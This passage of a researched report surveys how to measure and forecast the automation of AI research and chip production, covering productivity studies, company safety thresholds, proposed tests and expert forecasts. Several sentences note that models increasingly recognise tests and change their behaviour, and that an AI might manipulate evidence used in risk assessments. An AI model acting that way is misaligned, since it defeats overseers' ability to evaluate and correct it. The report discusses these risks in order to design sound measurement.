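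They conclude that most of the additional apps reach almost nobody. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month over the same period, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. The flat totals are more convincing, though they can't show whether the new apps are poor or people have no more time for apps.

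The data also misses software that companies write for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of businesses (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Software built this way would not appear in an app store, and neither would an AI company's better in-house tool for training models.

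### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

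The company reached the target in the tenth month. The study's main figure is a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests written per active developer, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, whether or not colleagues accepted them. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose 2.31-fold.

AI may not have caused all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by comparing them with developers whose AI use did not change. Their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect since adoption at only 1.14-fold to 1.18-fold, though they probably understate a gain that grows over time.

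A study by He and colleagues found that a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and took about nine months to double. The growth was associated with accumulated use, but the study could not separate the effect of experience from that of better models released over the same period. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of the coding agent Claude Code gained most after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models mattered more than experience. If so, a gain could reach every user within weeks of a release. If experience matters more, each new workplace would need months of practice.

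Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written review comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to be accepted than similar changes by the same author in the same month.

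Studies disagree about why AI-written code takes longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. A study by He and colleagues found more comments and longer waits, but no extra rounds.

The company removed much of its human review without an obvious drop in quality, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. Many of the old reviews may have been unnecessary, in which case the company could remove part of the bottleneck just by stopping them. But the share of changes undone does not capture security holes or code that will be hard to maintain, so problems may still appear later.

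Running the agents was expensive too. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Most companies could not simultaneously increase their use this fast, because the world's capacity to run agents has been growing about 4.6-fold a year.

### More agents, but no wider effect on profits

Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller companies it stayed at 22%. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

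The 37% is the share of companies that report any effect, so it would not change if the effect at those companies doubled. But the share reporting a large effect (at least 5% of operating profit) also stayed flat, at about 6%. The survey relies on people's own judgement, which METR's trials have shown to be unreliable about AI. Profit can also understate the gains, because competition can force companies to pass them on to customers as lower prices.

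The cost of running AI is becoming an obstacle, and about one in five respondents said it had limited their use. A model that can do a job but costs more than the person doing it will usually go unused. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by defining research as automatable only when AI can match human researchers at equal cost.

### Pauses for safety

A company may also hold back a working model that it can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns, and OpenAI held back a planned release. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, a measure of automation based on use would have dropped sharply, even though the model was as capable as before.

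A permanent rule can limit how quickly each generation of AI models helps build the next, whereas a single pause delays progress only once. If every new model had to undergo two months of safety tests before it could help with research, there could be at most six generations a year, however quickly AI designed them. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

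### Why a chip supplier may differ from an average firm

The field studies imply that the size of a gain in the production stack depends on which output is measured. A company with 2.8 times as many commits might have only 1.3 times as many releases. On the logarithmic scale used for elasticities, the first gain is about four times the second. In the earlier two-sector example, a threefold difference in the link from software to hardware determined whether progress slowed or accelerated. An estimate of this link based on how much code chip engineers write could therefore be badly wrong.

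But a chip supplier has some advantages over the average firm. It doesn't share the app makers' problem of finding users, because AI chips are in such short supply that it can sell nearly every additional working chip. Chip suppliers are also large companies, and large companies are adopting agents fastest. Respondents in advanced manufacturing, which includes semiconductors, cars and aircraft, mostly report using agents in supply chains and on the production line. But the group has only about 105 respondents, so it is weak evidence about chipmakers in particular.

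Their profits would be a poor guide to whether AI is helping, because a shortage raises profits even if nobody works any faster.

The disadvantages are mainly in the earlier stages of production, such as chipmaking. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Chipmakers depend on design tools and factory systems built up over decades. They also can't relax their checks as easily as a software company can. A developer can undo a bad change in minutes, but a mistake in a finished chip design can waste a whole tape-out. A chip supplier would therefore probably lose less of the benefit of AI to the work of finding customers than an app maker does, but more of it to checking.

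## How the thresholds could be tested

Adequacy, parity and supremacy all depend on what a sector would produce if its people or its AIs were removed, which nobody can observe. A test therefore needs a measurable proxy. AI companies have already had to look for one, because their safety policies call for extra precautions once AI can automate AI research.

### What companies count as automated research

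The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives two ways to reach its threshold. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation.

The first route depends on what the models could do, so Anthropic could reach the threshold this way while still employing everyone. If its research continued at the same pace without its researchers, it would also easily pass Cotra's 25% cut-off. But the factor of five makes the threshold easier to reach than it seems. A company that pays its researchers $1 billion could reach it with models that cost $5 billion to run, and might not own enough chips to run them.

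The second route requires the rate of progress in overall capabilities to double. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year. With about 4.5 ECI points per doubling of effective compute, the yearly gain would rise from about 14 points to about 28.

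Anthropic added this definition because readers could not tell whether an earlier version meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would be a far lower threshold. If labour has a weight of one third in research, doubling its productivity raises total research effort by only about 26%.

Anthropic does not commit to particular evaluations for deciding whether its models have reached a threshold. It decides this itself and plans to publish its reasoning in risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. In September 2026 it found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, but this doesn't establish whether the threshold was reached, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, while Anthropic's policy calls for a baseline without significant help from AI.

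OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the definition of Critical for self-improvement, which requires either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a model that causes a "generational model improvement" at five times the earlier speed for several months. At five times the normal rate in Anthropic's example, a full year of progress would multiply effective compute by about 59,000.

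The post objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" means. The complaint is fair because a company decides for itself which releases begin a new generation. The post also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in GPT-5.5's system card with no outside evaluators.

Its proposed replacement is to halt development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, but that would be hard to measure too. METR's tasks are already too short for the best models. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, points out that adding longer tasks requires someone to do each one to find out how long it takes. Fifty two-month tasks would therefore need more than eight years of skilled work.

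Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) describes assessing them with early-warning evaluations and a broader analysis of what a model can do. Since April 2026 the framework has treated automated research and misalignment as one domain. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

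No company is known to have declared that it has crossed its top threshold for automated research. Doing so would require the company to adopt expensive safeguards, so companies have a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that they haven't crossed it.

### Removing the people or the AIs

The most direct test would follow Cotra's definitions. A company would send its research staff home for a few weeks while the agents kept working, and later switch off the agents while the staff kept working. It would then compare progress in each period with normal progress.

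No leading company would run this test at scale, because it could lose its position to a competitor and because leaving agents in sole charge of the largest training clusters would be reckless.

Even a company willing to take its staff off research for a month would learn less than it hoped, because agents could spend that month running experiments the staff had already chosen, and their progress would look like independent research. Training a leading model takes about three months, so a shorter test might only show that agents can look after a training run designed by people. If the company switched off the agents instead, staff who had stopped writing code themselves would need time to get used to it again, so the first month would exaggerate how much the company depends on AI. Both errors make parity look closer than it is, although tools the agents had already built would keep helping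 the staff and partly offset the second error.

Measurements of progress are also noisy. At 15 ECI points a year, a company gains about 1.2 points in four weeks, and a 25% slowdown would reduce that gain by about 0.3 points. Epoch AI's estimates for the same model can shift by up to about a point between editions of the index. The slowdown would take about 14 weeks to make a difference of one point.

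A gap as large as the error is still weak evidence. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of half a point, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A convincing gap would be twice that, or 1.4 points, and would take nearly 20 weeks to appear. Scoring both models in the same edition would remove part of the error. Larger effects would show up sooner. If progress fell by 80% without people, the one-point gap would appear in just over four weeks.

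Pauses and outages sometimes create an unplanned test by removing the AIs. OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model in August did this, but most of the freed chips went to other projects, so the effect of losing those agents was mixed with a gain elsewhere. To learn from such an event, a company would have to record what each team had expected to finish without the interruption.

### Small projects with the doors closed

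A company could run the removal test on one project instead of its whole research programme. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing teams of people, teams of agents and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If all the teams get the same chips and time, the results are small-scale versions of the quantities in Cotra's definitions.

Suppose the task is to reduce the compute needed to train a small model. After a month, the mixed team has made training 8 times as efficient, the agents alone 5 times and the people alone 4 times. The agents beat the people, so this project has passed parity. Whether it passes the 25% cut-off depends on the unit. Without people, the efficiency factor falls from 8 to 5, a loss of about 38%. Counted in doublings, the gain falls from 3 to about 2.3, a loss of about 23%. Anyone who uses a percentage threshold should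 fix the unit in advance. Parity doesn't have this problem, because the agents' result is higher than the people's in either unit.

The choice of task and human team matters more. Agents do best on well-defined work that they can divide among many copies, and a weak human team makes any agent look good. A company could therefore decide whether it passes the test by choosing the task or the team. Human teams are also getting harder to recruit, as METR found in its trials.

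Closed projects can be too easy as a test of adequacy, because adequacy requires only that agents produce something. Second Thoughts gives the example of a 120-page book of near-nonsense that a program called Racter "wrote" in 1984, and that probably found a publisher only because a computer had produced it. One trivial speed-up in a training program would be a similar achievement. A sensible test would set a minimum, such as a tenth of the mixed team's progress, and require agents to reach it in several projects in a row.

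People also choose the question and the scoring program for a closed project, so it doesn't test an AI's judgement in making those choices. Other tests can cover part of that judgement. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of human and AI research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. Neither test requires an agent to devise a research programme, but both are easy to repeat with every new model.

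The models could also distort the results. Chan and colleagues point out that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time its models can automate research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, so it calls for checking whether an AI has manipulated the evidence. People, or at least a different developer's model, would need to score a test of automation.

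### Varying researchers and compute separately

Closed projects measure what agents can do with a given number of chips. They don't show how much a million more agents would add if the supply of chips stayed the same, which the growth models depend on heavily. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment keeps better teams from attracting more chips, which would make compute look more useful than it is.

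Running the experiment with people would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to be informative. In the model with two equally weighted inputs, it raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 47% if it is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. Few managers could tell these gains apart. With ten times as many researchers, effort rises 1.8-fold at the lower elasticity and 4.6-fold at the higher one, a difference that even a rough experiment could detect. No manager has seen a tenfold increase in staff with no extra chips, but a company could give one team ten times as many agents. It would have to count the chips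 that run the agents separately from those that run the experiments.

A manager who expects the survey to influence next year's budget has a reason to exaggerate the value of whatever the team lacks. Asking about past changes, such as the last time a team's allocation of chips doubled, would make the answers easier to check.

### A list of what researchers do

A count of automated tasks can show where people are still needed, but it cannot establish that AI research has passed a threshold. Economists study automation using the US government's O*NET database, which describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are too broad for AI research. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything they do.

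Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running things includes watching training runs for problems, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping deployed models available to users. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on the scale that Anthropic later used for its index.

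The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the total depends on how finely someone divides the work. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, it leads 25% of the list. Splitting each of those 15 tasks in two would raise the figure to 40% with no change in the work. Weighting tasks by the hours people spent on them before automation would prevent this. Using current hours would be worse, because a fully automated task would have a weight of zero.

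Some tasks may also disappear instead of being done by AI. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share results in other ways.

If the list instead changes with the job, it can hide progress. Second Thoughts identifies this problem in a proposal to measure the share of open requests on software projects that an AI could handle. Developers would quickly use AI to clear those requests, leaving the ones that were too hard for it, so the share would stay near zero. Counting the completed requests that AI had handled would avoid this, but it would measure adoption with a delay.

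### What the company's books could show

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including the team comparisons. Some of the most informative would use records that companies already keep or could easily collect.

A permission list would show which actions AI systems may take without human approval. If only a person can start a large training run, research at that company would soon stop without people, however capable the models were. The list can't measure ability, but a company would struggle to argue that its agents ran the research if they had no permission to start it. Whenever managers approve a major decision, a short survey could record whether an AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation unchanged, though staff might understate the AI's part to protect their reputation.

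A company's research headcount is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because it can rise even during rapid automation. As long as AI can't do every task, it may make each human researcher more valuable, and the company may hire more of them.

The share of research spending that goes to compute has a different weakness, which is that it can rise even if no task has passed from a person to an AI. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on chips has a compute share of 67%. Buying twice as many chips raises it to 80%.

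Cunningham and colleagues would divide the spending further into staff, experiments, data and the cost of running AI researchers. They also ask companies for the training compute of models released since 2024, more detailed staff numbers, and total research spending adjusted for prices. Companies would have to make that adjustment themselves, because chips get cheaper while human researchers don't, and no standard price index covers both.

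The cost of running AI researchers is especially useful because it provides a threshold someone could look up. A company that spends sensibly keeps buying each input until the last dollar on any of them brings the same progress, so an input's share of the budget roughly equals its elasticity. By older estimates, one ECI point is worth 15% to 35% more AI workers. In the paper's calibration, self-sustaining acceleration requires one point to raise research effort by about 15%. Running AI researchers would therefore have to take up about half of the research budget at the high estimate and essentially all of it at the low estimate.

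No company has published this share. A share of 5% would be good evidence against a self-sustaining loop, and 60% would be a warning. A company could make the share look smaller by charging its researchers very little to use its models, so the calculation should use market prices.

Spending on AI researchers doesn't show whether their work reaches the next model. Burtsev calls the fraction of the potential gain that gets through the development process "operational closure". Only the gain that gets through counts towards his reproduction number. With a potential gain of 0.9, a closure of 0.6 and research getting harder at a rate of 0.6, the number is 0.9. If quicker review raised closure to 0.8, the number would be 1.2, and research would pass the threshold with no improvement in the AI itself. A company could estimate closure by randomly sampling improvements that agents had proposed and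 checking a few months later how many it had used and how much of the promised gain remained.

Outsiders are unlikely to see the best of this evidence. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results as the least sensitive and AI's role in major decisions as among the most sensitive. They suggest that companies report the sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide figures.

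### Hours, people and build times in production

The same tests need some changes for factories. Parity is hard to apply in a plant that can't run without both its people and its control software, because removing either one causes a total loss of output. Parity also requires separating AI from ordinary automation, since chip factories relied on machines long before today's models. Adequacy is easier to test because it concerns only what happens without people.

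One possible measure is the number of hours a factory runs unattended. If a fab has 500 machines and each needs a technician once every 500 hours on average, someone has to step in about once an hour. For the fab to have an even chance of running for a week without a visit, each machine would have to average about 14 years between visits.

Adequacy is less demanding, because a fab with several machines of each kind could lose some of them and still finish wafers. The test should therefore measure how long output takes to fall by half, and then to zero. Wafers take weeks to pass through a fab, and the plant holds stocks of chemicals and spare parts, so it could keep producing for a while after people left. A convincing test would have to last longer than those stocks. Engineers could estimate the result by simulation, without emptying the building, if the owner logged every visit and noted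 what would have stopped without it.

The number of people per thousand wafers would show whether a fab was getting closer to adequacy. However, a company can improve this figure by outsourcing. If a fab with 2,000 employees moves 500 maintenance jobs to a contractor, its own headcount falls by 25% without any automation. The count therefore has to include contractors and, ideally, equipment suppliers' staff.

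In chip design, a test could measure the time from the start of a project to volume production. The starting date would need to be fixed in advance, because a team that explores ideas informally for six months before opening a project would look six months faster. Dates for tape-out and the first working chip would show which part of the schedule had shortened. In process engineering, the number of test rounds needed to reach a target yield would show whether AI was helping engineers learn more from each wafer, as long as the new process was about as unfamiliar as the last one.

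Tests should compare build times for fabs, data centres and power stations within one country, because China builds much faster than most of the West. Crew-hours per unit of capacity would help to show whether the work itself had become more efficient or the owner had hired more crews. Tests should also count projects that never open, because an average without them would make construction look easier than it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

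Tests for data and deployment should measure quality as well as speed. For data, a developer could train one copy of a model on tasks that AI wrote and checked without human help, and another on tasks from human experts, then compare them on work neither had seen. For deployment, a firm could drop human approval for a random half of its low-risk changes. If that half produced more working releases and no more faults than the other half, this small part of deployment would have reached supremacy.

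### Counting the people the stack needs

Cotra's proposed map of the whole stack would show how many humans "could drop dead today" without affecting the AIs. Employment figures alone can't show this, because a firm may employ people it could do without.

Cotra also suggests milestones short of full self-sufficiency, including one in which a thousand people without special skills wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work under an AI's direction. The count should therefore separate people needed for their knowledge from people needed only for physical labor. If AI learned everything that fab technicians know, the first number could fall sharply while the second stayed the same.

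Lee doubts that thousands of people would be enough, because the remaining work is spread over many places. For example, a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. Suppose the stack needs 20 million people and AI does 99% of their work. The remaining 1% equals 200,000 full-time jobs. But if that work is spread over 100,000 sites and each needs one person present at all times, covering every shift takes about 420,000 people working 40 hours a week. A map of the stack would therefore have to record where people work as well as how much work they do.

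Lee would also watch the ratio of humanoid to specialised robots that companies make. In his view, rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people were still doing the last few percent of the work. Cotra cares less about the type of robot, as long as machines take over more of the stack. Counting the people still working in the stack would settle that disagreement better than tracking robot sales.

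Cotra and Lee don't discuss any existing version of this map. The table lists tests that would fill in parts of it, as well as tests for AI research.

| Stage | Threshold | Observable | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Adequacy | Agents' progress on several closed projects in a row | People chose the questions and the scoring |
| AI research | Parity | Agents' progress compared with a human team's, with equal chips and time | Choice of task and skill of the human team |
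| AI research | Self-sustaining acceleration | Share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers | Internal prices and old estimates of what an ECI point is worth |
| Data | Adequacy | Gain from training tasks that AI wrote and checked alone | Loopholes in the scoring that nobody has noticed |
| Chip design | Parity | The same chip block from agents alone and from engineers alone | Tests and reference designs that people wrote |
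| Process engineering | Parity | Test rounds to reach a target yield, with agents alone and engineers alone | Similarity to an earlier process |
| Chip factories | Adequacy | Hours until unattended output stops | Unfinished wafers and stocks of parts |
| Data centres and power | Adequacy | Human crew-hours per megawatt, and whether they reach zero | Work moved to suppliers |
| Deployment | Supremacy | Working releases with and without human approval | Agents get the easier changes |
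| Whole stack | Adequacy | Number of people it cannot do without | Jobs that exist but are not needed |

### Faster stages or bigger budgets

A stage could pass an automation threshold without speeding up, or speed up without passing one. Testing whether faster AI research has sped up the stack requires comparing each stage's output with its inputs. Three explanations for faster growth would each show up differently in the data.

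| Measure | Only research sped up | The whole stack sped up | More money bought the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per unit of human labour and compute | Rises | Rises | Flat or falling |
| Time from chip design to production | Unchanged | Falls | Roughly unchanged |
| Crew-hours per unit of new factory capacity | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged or rising |
| Chips per worker, suppliers included | On the old trend | Above the old trend | On the old trend |
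| Prices of scarce parts | Rise if demand for AI rises | Fall as supply catches up | Rise |

Researchers have to adjust spending for input prices before comparing it with output. If a chipmaker doubles its spending and its inputs cost 25% more, it has bought only 1.6 times as much. If its output also rises 1.6-fold, the extra inputs explain the whole increase. If output doubles, each unit of input yields 25% more than before, and AI is one possible reason.

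The order in which software research, chip design and construction speed up could also help show whether AI is the cause. A better model can change software research within weeks, but a chip project started the same day may take two years or more to reach the market. AI would therefore be a better explanation if the three sped up one after another, with gaps that matched their usual delays. A simultaneous speedup, with all three in the same quarter, would more likely come from a surge in spending or demand.

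Revenue from better models can pay for more fabs, so money and AI can both explain the same growth. In that case, AI enlarges the stack without making any factory more efficient, and the measures in the table would classify the growth as bought with money. To identify this revenue loop, Cunningham and colleagues would want to know how much a gain in capability adds to a company's revenue and how much it lowers the cost of raising funds.

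A manufacturer with several similar fabs could run a cleaner test by introducing an AI system in a randomly chosen half of them first. Demand, prices and general progress would affect both halves alike, so a lasting difference between them would probably be due to the AI. Even eight fabs would be a small sample, but each has hundreds of machines and a long record of repairs, so even a modest drop in idle time could be detectable within months. The effect on building new fabs would take much longer to measure, because each one takes years to build and counts as a single observation.

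## Forecasts of the thresholds, and how to set probabilities

Nobody has run most of these tests, so the only dates for the thresholds come from forecasts. The forecasts differ by decades, partly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are predicting different events. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. (A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

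Cotra described an example to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. The moderator of a panel she sat on defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do everything humans can do, and asked the panellists about it. About seven of the ten thought it would more likely than not exist by 2030. Later, about eight of the ten said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years, which is hard to reconcile with machines that can do every job. When Cotra pressed them, some switched to a much weaker definition of AGI and said it more or less existed already.

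### When AI might take over research

In early 2026, Cotra thought that agents left to do AI research alone would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that research had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years. She expected parity about two years after that. She thought supremacy would follow within another year, because AI companies would by then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. That last step is the most doubtful, because the growth models disagree about how much millions of extra researchers could do with a limited supply of chips.

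In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt puts his median for AI research parity at early 2031 and quotes Cotra's as early 2030. He defines parity as the point at which a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028, and a 26% chance of a stricter milestone, at which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. The small difference suggests that he expects AI to reach the second milestone soon after the first.

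Greenblatt had previously given full automation by that date a probability of about 15%. He changed his estimate largely because of how well AI does on very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. On two projects, each large enough to take people between 3 and 30 person-years, his agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On such tasks, agents can write their own tests and revise the software until it passes, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. On a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well, his agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Little of today's AI research consists purely of easily checked work, so the result on the software projects is weaker evidence for full automation than its size suggests.

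Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when AI will reach a narrower milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The milestone is parity in one part of research, and people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

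Part of the change came from METR's time horizons, which had been growing faster than the two men had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

As a simplified example, suppose the horizon is now one hour. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, which is 44 months at the new rate. Together, the shorter required horizon and the faster doubling bring the date forward by about two years. The doubling time is at least estimated from data, whereas the required horizon is a judgement about how good a coder has to be.

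Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast about a harder milestone, an AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement. According to The Decoder, in May 2026 he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. Such an AI would far exceed the adequacy threshold. It might still fall short of parity, because people working without AI might build a better successor or build one sooner.

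OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but it has not given a probability of meeting that target. Companies set targets partly to motivate staff and attract investors, so the date is only weak evidence of when OpenAI will succeed.

### When production might follow

Greenblatt reports that Cotra's median forecast for production parity is mid-2032. His own median for a similar milestone is late 2034. His milestone covers everything that helps to maintain and improve the AI stack or to win a war, including mining, construction and military strategy. It requires fully autonomous manufacturing, although he allows a brief period for converting robots and factories to new uses. Some of the gap may therefore come from the military part of his definition rather than from a disagreement about factories.

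In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra expected AI to beat the best human experts at all remote work by some point probably in the early 2030s. She thought it could control enough machinery to make more of itself within perhaps another year or two, at first by using human workers to build its robots. Building a single robot factory takes at least about two years in most Western countries. Her forecast is easier to believe if earlier AI systems have already automated much of the stack by then, as she expects.

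In January 2026, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep growing for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

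In conversation with Lee, Cotra can also imagine a route that does not depend on humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Even an unlikely second route raises the total probability. If robots had a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient by some date and the other route had an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%.

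| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra | Research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Research parity, compared with the AI of 2020 | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |
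| Cotra | Production parity | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in the AI stack and in war | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |

### What surveys about AGI measure

Larger groups of forecasters mostly answer questions about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median forecast for when this will happen is 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, is 2047.

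The panel defines AGI as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI research could reach parity long before that, since an AI that is mediocre at law or accounting could still be excellent at research. Chip production could still be far from adequacy afterwards, because the definition leaves out physical work. Comparing AI with individual professionals also doesn't show what a whole sector would produce without people.

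Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two popular AGI questions. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Both dates are for when one system will pass a fixed set of tests. The tests for the second include assembling a model car, but a robot that can do this may be unable to repair a lithography machine. Neither question requires the system to be in use in a laboratory or factory.

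### How earlier forecasts fared

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. All three used the same basic method, basing their dates on how much computing the human brain does, but the dates spanned thirty years. Moravec's first date was much too early, and the others could still turn out right.

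Recent forecasts about software have often underestimated progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Greenblatt reports making a similar mistake. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looks about 20 times as long.

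Kokotajlo's group made the opposite error in AI 2027, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. A year later, Kokotajlo judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and noted that at this pace the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

Opinions can also change within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and had completely reversed his view two months later. Such fast changes are a reason to give a range of dates and to be slightly skeptical of anyone's latest median forecast.

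Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt puts the probability at about 6%, though he had to supply a precise definition himself. He gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also named intermediate steps that people could check sooner.

Physical technology has often fallen short of forecasts. Lee's delivery robots and self-driving cars, for example, both spread more slowly than early results had suggested. A forecaster could reasonably move an initial estimate for research earlier and one for production later, although a handful of cases is weak evidence for either change. High benchmark scores also don't mean a sector has been automated, so experts who underestimated benchmark progress may still be right about parity.

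The best forecasters earned their records on questions about the much nearer future. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days away, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters on one evolving set of questions, and in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest about events within a season. These results don't show that people or AI can forecast developments in factories ten years ahead.

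### From research to production in steps

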